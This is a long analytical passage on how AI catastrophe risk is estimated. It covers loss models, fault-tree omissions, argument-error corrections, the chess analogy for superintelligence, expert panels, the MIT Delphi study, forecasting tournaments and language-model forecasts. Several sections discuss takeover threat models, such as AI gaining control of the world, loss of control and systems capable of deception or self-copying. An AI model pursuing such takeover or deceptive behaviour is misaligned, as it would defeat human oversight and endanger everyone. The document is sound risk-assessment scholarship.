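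The expected yearly loss from each type of catastrophe is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss. Suppose underwriters expect one scenario once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion, and another once in 1,000 years at a cost of $1 trillion. The first adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss and the second adds $1 billion. If the scenarios do not overlap, their frequencies add up to a 0.6% chance each year that at least one will happen. This approach can produce a total for the scenarios it covers. Carpenter and colleagues develop the mathematics but do not estimate that total for AI.

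Records can supply frequencies and losses only for events that have already happened, so estimates for imagined events rest entirely on judgment. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the expected loss, but the comparison assumes that the underwriters' frequencies are sound and that their errors about losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate the risk from vivid scenarios, adding more of these scenarios will make the estimate of expected loss less accurate.

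It is also hard to assign a frequency to a detailed story. An attack on one particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is almost impossible, so underwriters must decide how broad a class of attacks the story represents, and the frequency they choose depends heavily on that decision. Even perfect underwriting would cover only events that have happened or that someone has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave unimagined events out of the estimate and warn that people who have speculated a lot could become overconfident about them.

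The experts at the workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues discussed models of narrower scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack. One method uses past attacks to estimate the damage without AI. Experts then use a system's benchmark scores to judge how much it would improve an attacker's chances at each step, and a computer runs the model many times to produce a range for the yearly damage. The past attacks and benchmark scores are measurements, but experts must judge how a score relates to real attacks, because a benchmark shows that a system can do something, not how often anyone will use it to cause harm.

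Most such models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ignoring such links makes the estimate for the whole attack too low. Modelling them becomes laborious as the number of inputs grows, since five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

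Participants at the workshop also warned that many current models may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because modellers have time for only a few scenarios. A lower bound is enough to compare two safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe. The total is also a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against real catastrophes, as modellers can with floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models built on different assumptions and seeing where they agree. Agreement would be less reassuring if all the models left out the same scenarios.

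Sienicki and Sienicki go further in separating the structure of the problem from its numbers. They list different factors for different threat models. For example, autonomy and strategic skill matter much less for a system that follows a terrorist's instructions than for one that acts on its own. Multiplying all the factors together would therefore be a mistake, because a system with no autonomy would score zero even if it could help someone build a weapon. They use no measured inputs, describe their scores as uncalibrated and decline to estimate any probability.

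They do provide a way to keep track of the outcomes. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E a permanent outcome such as extinction or disempowerment, and Q the chance of avoiding every such outcome if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which does not require a disaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability, humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss if it happens, and disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 2% probability. The total is then 0.5% plus 2%, or 2.5%. A tree that starts from a disaster would leave out the 2%, which is four-fifths of the total.

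### The branches nobody draws

A tree can only include the failures its builders think of. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Fault trees*, which tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to divide 100 such failures among the branches. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems".

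Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. If they had noticed everything that was missing, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems". The table compares how much they assigned to that branch with how much they should have assigned, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
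|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | – |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Almost everyone knows that a flat battery can stop a car from starting, but people who saw a fault tree without the battery branch did not allow nearly enough for that cause. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a problem more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Someone who lists cyberattacks and biological attacks separately may therefore give misuse more weight than someone who lists misuse as a single path.

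For AI, the effect of a missing path depends on what is being estimated. When an estimator adds up the probabilities of the listed paths, missing paths make the total too low. If the listed paths add up to 2% and account for only 53% of the true risk, as in the second row, the true figure is 3.8%. If they account for 39%, as in the third row, it is 5.1%. But when people assume that a catastrophe has happened and divide the probability among its possible causes, a missing path makes the listed ones look too likely. In the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, which used this second method, the median share for "other" was 20%. The car experiment suggests that 20% may have been too low.

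The fault-tree study by Fischhoff and colleagues does not show how much people underestimate the paths missing from a model of AI catastrophe. The researchers had a full tree for comparison, and the mechanics they tested had seen thousands of cars that would not start, but nobody has a full tree for AI catastrophe. An estimator can ask several groups to list paths separately and see how many each group missed, but that will not reveal a path that all of them missed.

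### When the argument may be wrong

A risk calculation can fail in several ways, and leaving out a branch is one of them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider what a reader should believe after seeing a careful study that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the study's argument is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or not, so:

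P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the chain rule to both terms gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The study gives only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure.

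Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the study's estimate had been one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. But the total depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Raising that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the total to about 1 in 10,000. The study contains almost no information about that probability, so a reader has to get it from somewhere else.

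Ord and colleagues use retractions to roughly estimate how often arguments fail. Journals covered by a large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers. Under a statistical model, this rate would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But medicine may be more prone to error than physics.

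To estimate the reliability of a particular argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

All three have failed in the past. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the physics of cooling that the Earth was at most a few hundred million years old, but his theory left out radioactivity and the movement of heat inside the planet. In 1954 American physicists treated one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb as inert, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

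Simple mistakes are common even when lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply dosing errors in 1–2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. If an argument has a 99% chance of using an adequate theory, a 95% chance of using an adequate model and a 99.9% chance of correct calculations, it has a 6% chance of being flawed.

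If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is why it mattered that physicists had more than one argument for the safety of particle colliders.

Uncertainty about an argument could mean that the risk is either higher or lower than stated, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to 100%. Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's six premises is 0.00002%. If his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the estimate rises to about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. Under the same assumptions, Soares's 77% falls only to 76%, because the 5% alternative gets only 1% of the weight.

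For estimates between about 5% and 50%, the formula has less effect unless the argument is quite likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives a 5% risk but has a 30% chance of being flawed. The combined estimate is 3.8% if the risk would be 1% when the model is flawed, and 9.5% if it would be 20%. Model error is therefore a strong reason to distrust an extremely low estimate of AI risk, but not a general reason to raise a moderate one.

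### Predicting the outcome without the path

Some people who consider catastrophe very likely do not try to list the paths. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book includes a story of how this could happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the story is only an example, because nobody can know the actual course of events. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path to it.

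The standard comparison is to chess, where an amateur cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as a grandmaster, but can predict who will win. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a club player argues that a stronger opponent's greater experience matters less than people think, but he says no when a listener asks whether he would bet a lot of money on beating that opponent.

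If the comparison holds, it in effect gives the catch-all for missing branches a large probability, without describing anything in it. A list of attacks that humans have thought of would leave out those that only a more intelligent opponent could find. Blocking every listed path would therefore not make people safe, and a low total probability for those paths would not show that the overall risk is low.

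Chess players have good grounds for such confidence, because every serious player has a rating based on past results. If one player is rated d points above another, the standard formula predicts that the stronger one will score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,550, and a world champion might have 2,850. The 700-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 98%. This estimate doesn't require knowing Stockfish's moves, because thousands of earlier games have shown how much a difference in rating matters.

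No such record exists for a contest between AI and humanity. Nobody has a rating for gaining control of the world, and there are no past results to show how much an advantage in intelligence helps. A chess rating is no substitute, because a chess program like Stockfish can't negotiate. The prediction about AI therefore has to rest on an argument about intelligence in general.

A prediction can be sound even without a record of similar cases. People can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without tracing the path of each molecule, and someone who had never seen ice could predict it from the laws of heat. But physicists have tested those laws in many other cases, and there is no comparable theory of how intelligence leads to power. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the human conquest of other species as some evidence, but its relevance to AI depends on the choice of reference class.

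Chess also gives both sides equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero, another program far stronger than any human, earned its reputation in games played from equal positions. The paper puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of an extra pawn at about 200 points, so a champion rated 2,800 could cancel out the program's advantage by starting three and a half pawns ahead. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies, which might be worth far more than those pawns.

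The handicap argument has limits. Programs trained to play without a knight have beaten grandmasters in fast games, so skill can overcome a larger disadvantage than the simple conversion suggests. Humanity's advantage would also shrink if companies and governments gave AI control of factories and armies before any conflict began.

Timothy B. Lee makes a different objection in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He doubts that any intelligence could perfectly understand and control systems as complex as a war or an election. Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. The better player wins less reliably when chance and hidden information matter more, and skill has no effect on a coin toss. A defender of the chess comparison can reply that AI would need only a large enough advantage over the people opposing it, not perfect control. The size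 of the advantage needed depends on how much skill affects the outcome, which can't be inferred from chess results.

The chess comparison also assumes conflicting aims. A chess opponent is trying to win by definition, but people dispute whether an AI system's aims would conflict with human survival. Even without describing a path, the argument depends on three claims: that AI becomes far more capable than people, that its aims conflict with theirs, and that superior ability then decides the outcome. Someone who gives these claims probabilities of 90%, 80% and 90%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a 65% chance of catastrophe, while probabilities of 50%, 30% and 50% give 7.5%.

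The chess comparison supports only the last of the three claims, and only if the world is enough like a chessboard. Suppose the second person fully accepts the comparison and raises the last figure from 50% to 100%. Their estimate doubles to 15% but remains far below 65%, because they still doubt that AI will become so capable and that its aims will conflict with ours.

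## What surveys, forecasting tournaments and expert panels report

Most of the numbers in a model of AI catastrophe are people's judgments. Researchers can also skip the model and ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is, which is called elicitation. Studies of AI risk have used three main designs.

In a one-off survey, each person answers once, usually alone. Such surveys are cheap enough to run with thousands of people, but respondents do not have to defend their answers and do not hear arguments for changing them.

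In a forecasting tournament, participants make forecasts over weeks or months, and organisers normally pay whoever gave the most accurate probabilities once the outcomes are known. That can't work for human extinction, and a prize paid in 2100 would motivate few people today. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, instead offered bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. According to Hadshar, who described the results with the institute, the 169 participants forecast first alone, then in teams of experts or teams of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

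In a Delphi study, like MIT's, experts receive anonymous feedback between rounds instead of debating openly. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the feedback exposes misunderstandings about the question.

### Mass death and smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 was the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

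The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, so it can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared two sets of forecasts, made nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

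In the ninth wave, the institute asked experts for the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. It also asked for an estimate with no assumption about the pace, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that estimate. The table shows the experts' median answers.

| Assumed AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
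|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey closed on June 10, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. A tenth wave ran from June 16 to July 7, but it covered benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports. The panel therefore gave its latest figures on catastrophe before the incident.

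The public gave a 35% chance of the smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the first such event would happen, assuming there is one. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 (62% × 25%) and 31% by 2035 (62% × 50%). These are approximations because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the individual products.

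The panel members seem to have had fairly ordinary mechanisms in mind for the smaller event, none of which requires an AI system to escape human control. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Forecasters disagreed about what would count as a mass-death catastrophe caused by AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main dangers that do not involve AI were still substantial. If terrorists used a chatbot while designing a pathogen, the first group would probably attribute the pandemic to AI, while the second might not. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk of such catastrophes this century to AI under rapid progress, compared with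 about 30% under slow progress.

Forecasters also had different AI systems in mind. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Most of the experts' risk estimates for 2030 are therefore mainly about weaker systems than the ones considered by someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028.

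The scenarios narrow this difference, but they don't cover every view. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the panel's slow scenario assumes contested advances, such as in household robots. Someone who expects less progress than that has no scenario that fits, but can still answer the version of the question that doesn't assume one.

### Eighteen risks above ten per cent

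*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full report of MIT's Delphi study, describes three rounds held between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming organisations and governments add no safeguards, and once assuming they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

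| Risk | No added safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%. The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

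The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated the 18 risks are, so estimates of at least 10% for each do not by themselves make a catastrophe nearly certain. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were 18 descriptions of the same catastrophe, it would still be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

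The categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an unintended failure. An AI system that helped make a bioweapon could therefore belong there or under weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems, could cause either kind of harm. Two experts could record the same catastrophe under different headings, or assign the same probability to a heading while imagining different catastrophes.

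The Delphi study listed 24 risks but did not produce agreement on a threat model. When asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% included power centralisation, the second most common.

### Comparing the panel with the Delphi study

The two studies appear to contradict each other. The panel's answers imply a 16% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030. Their threshold for deaths was much higher, at one million, but their threshold for financial loss was also $100 billion.

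Any single AI-driven event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also count under the panel's question. A forecaster who accepted both figures would therefore have to attribute about six of the 21.5 percentage points to harms outside that question.

Some of those harms are intangible. On the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, a global collapse of democracy is catastrophic even if nobody dies. Experts gave one overall answer for ten areas of harm, so their figures can't be divided among deaths, money and damage to institutions. Intangible harm is an obvious way for false information or power centralisation to become catastrophic, but it is a less natural explanation for the 21.0% that experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks.

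Gradual financial losses could also matter, because the panel's question was about an event, whereas a Delphi expert could add up losses over five years. Even under slow AI progress, the panel's median forecasts imply about $170 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI from 2026 to 2030, if losses rise steadily between the years it forecast. Only part of this crime would involve AI, and much of it is fraud, which the Delphi study treats separately. Still, losses can reach $100 billion without a dramatic event.

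The estimates also differ in their assumptions about safeguards. Panel members forecast what they thought would happen, including any new safeguards, while the Delphi figure of 21.5% assumes no new safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, the Delphi figure drops to 12%. An expert who considered both futures equally likely would give about 17%, already close to the panel's 16%.

The Delphi figures are also means, whereas the panel's are medians. If nine people give a risk 5% and a tenth gives it 100%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14.5%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the Delphi answers were equally lopsided, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%. They were probably less lopsided, because experts had to spread their points over five levels and could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

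The five levels may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how bad the harm would be could put 20% on each level, including "catastrophic". The Delphi experts didn't just split their estimates evenly, because that would give an average severity of 3 out of 5, and dangerous capabilities scored 3.49. But it is easier to write 0.08% in a blank box than to give a named level almost no probability, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5% even with safeguards.

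Together, these differences are more than large enough to explain the gap, so both studies could be right. But the studies do not confirm each other, because with so many adjustments a reader could reconcile almost any two figures.

The panel's forecast of mass death, 0.3% by 2030, is much further from the Delphi result. The two figures are compatible if only about one in 70 of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind would kill a tenth of humanity. That is plausible, because such a death toll would be about 800 times the Delphi threshold.

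### The 2023 survey and the 2022 tournament

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 1,321 answered the most general version of its extinction question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

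That version of the question had no deadline and did not mention a mechanism, so two researchers who both answered 5% could have been thinking of different events, such as a rogue system in the 2030s and a slow loss of influence over several centuries. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Existential threats did not feature prominently in the answers, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

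The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% probability and worry more about a lesser harm that seems certain. But if researchers rarely mention extinction unprompted, many of the 2023 respondents may have made up a number on the spot, without a definite threat model. Surveys can also measure support for a policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a researcher could hold that view with an estimate of 2% or 50%.

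Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to think and had to explain their forecasts. The median expert on AI gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives figures for all causes together. Experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, while superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

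Few participants changed their minds, even though the Forecasting Research Institute paid them for persuading others. One participant commented on the announcement that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Another doubted that written comment threads could settle such complex disagreements. The institute later brought together a smaller group of sceptics and worried experts. The two sides' starting estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were even further apart, at 0.12% and 20%, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

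Two patterns in the tournament suggest that disagreement about how AI would cause extinction only partly explains the gap. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. They may have expected AI to make those dangers worse, or they may have thought civilisation was fragile in general. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed on 45 shorter-range forecasts, though they disagreed about what would follow.

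### Who chooses to answer

People who are already worried about AI may be more willing to take part in a study of its risks. An extreme example is the audience for a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a discussion after the talk, the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after the event.

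They took the general question from the 2023 survey and asked respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023, so his arguments that evening cannot explain the difference. People who already took the danger seriously were more likely to come to an evening lecture with that title. The added assumption probably raised the answers too, because it rules out much of what governments might do to prevent a catastrophe. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023.

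After the event, the median moved to the range from 60% to 80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range. Because people answered in ranges, a median calculated this way can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. About 61% of people chose the same range both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The talk also gave the whole audience the same mechanism to think about. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show a trend, but newcomers may have been responding to the first detailed threat model they had heard, while the experts had already compared it with others. Some people may also have felt pressure to give a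 higher answer.

Selection affects the more careful studies too. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The MIT researchers sent 826 invitations to their Delphi study, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of the people invited completed it. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

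Public statements by individuals are even more selective, because people with striking views have more reason to announce them and journalists have more reason to report them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates from researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

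These figures are far above the panel's 0.3% for a less extreme outcome by 2030. Some people with direct experience of the most advanced systems are clearly very worried, but three statements are too few to establish how common that view is among their colleagues. The three estimates also cover different time horizons and assume different conditions, so the gaps between them may overstate or understate how much the researchers disagree.

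### Language models as respondents

In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at each reasoning setting. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in the 2023 survey were about five times as spread out.

The models' near-unanimous agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had investigated the question separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the 2023 survey and its results. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Their median of 10% also lies between the survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2%, as it might if they were repeating a rough average of what people have written. Developers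 also train models to respond in similar ways to sensitive questions, which could narrow the range further.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

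If the correlation between the 241 models is 0.5, they are only as informative as about two independent models, and even at 0.1 the equivalent is fewer than ten. Adding another thousand similar models would hardly raise either number. Nobody knows the true correlation for this question, but the models share training data, so a value near zero is hard to believe.

The agreement also looks stronger because Kauk averaged each model's five answers. Nearly half of the variation among single answers came from repeating the same question to the same model.

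Kauk found that typical estimates rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might reproduce the views of worried experts more faithfully. The results fit either explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has four leading language models search the web, read sources and submit forecasts with reasons every week. On September 10, their median probability that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times the human experts' figures for a similar question. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

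The models made these forecasts three months after the human panel and could take the Hugging Face break-in into account. Searching for evidence does not make their forecasts independent, because all four models can find the same articles and the panel's published answers. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to less traditional ones.

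Kauk also required the models to choose one main cause from loss of control, a competitive race, organisational failures and malicious use. They chose loss of control in 88% of their answers. Human specialists seem far more divided. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, the median share was 20% for "other" and no more than 12.5% for any named scenario.

Part of this contrast comes from the question formats. The 2020 survey split loss of control into several scenarios, which Kauk's list combines into one. The survey also let people divide their probability, while each model had to name a single cause. A model that gave loss of control a 40% share and each of the other three causes 20% would name loss of control every time, so 88% of answers could name it even if every model gave it a share below 50%.

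## Tests of the forecasters' numbers

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use the result, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also answered questions with nearer deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what happened. It covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025, which were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

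### Scores on short-range questions

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long texts.

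| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the first olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the tournament.

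By Bayes' rule, each of the four results should shift a reader's trust towards the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the factors gives 65, but this is valid only if the results are independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined factor should be much closer to that of a single result.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI scores could reflect general optimism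 about technology as well as a better understanding of AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

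The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule always gives extinction a probability of zero, and it would be right every year until extinction happened. If a forecaster does worse than this rule on ordinary questions, that is therefore weak evidence that they exaggerate the risk of catastrophe.

Scores are also of little use for comparing forecasts close to zero. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and the experts' 3% will score 0.0009. That difference is about 100 times smaller than the difference between forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event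 that happens. The evidence would favour 0.38% over 3% by 20 to 1 only after about 110 independent questions on which the groups gave these same probabilities and the events didn't happen.

The institute also checked whether participants with better short-range scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy does not help a reader choose between the high and low estimates. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range risk. But luck also has a large effect on scores over 38 questions, several of them related, and would hide any modest correlation.

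The AI results are more useful for estimating how soon powerful systems will arrive. Someone who relied on the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress should now expect those systems earlier. Their estimate of the risk need not rise much if they think people would very probably keep control of them, as the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises did.

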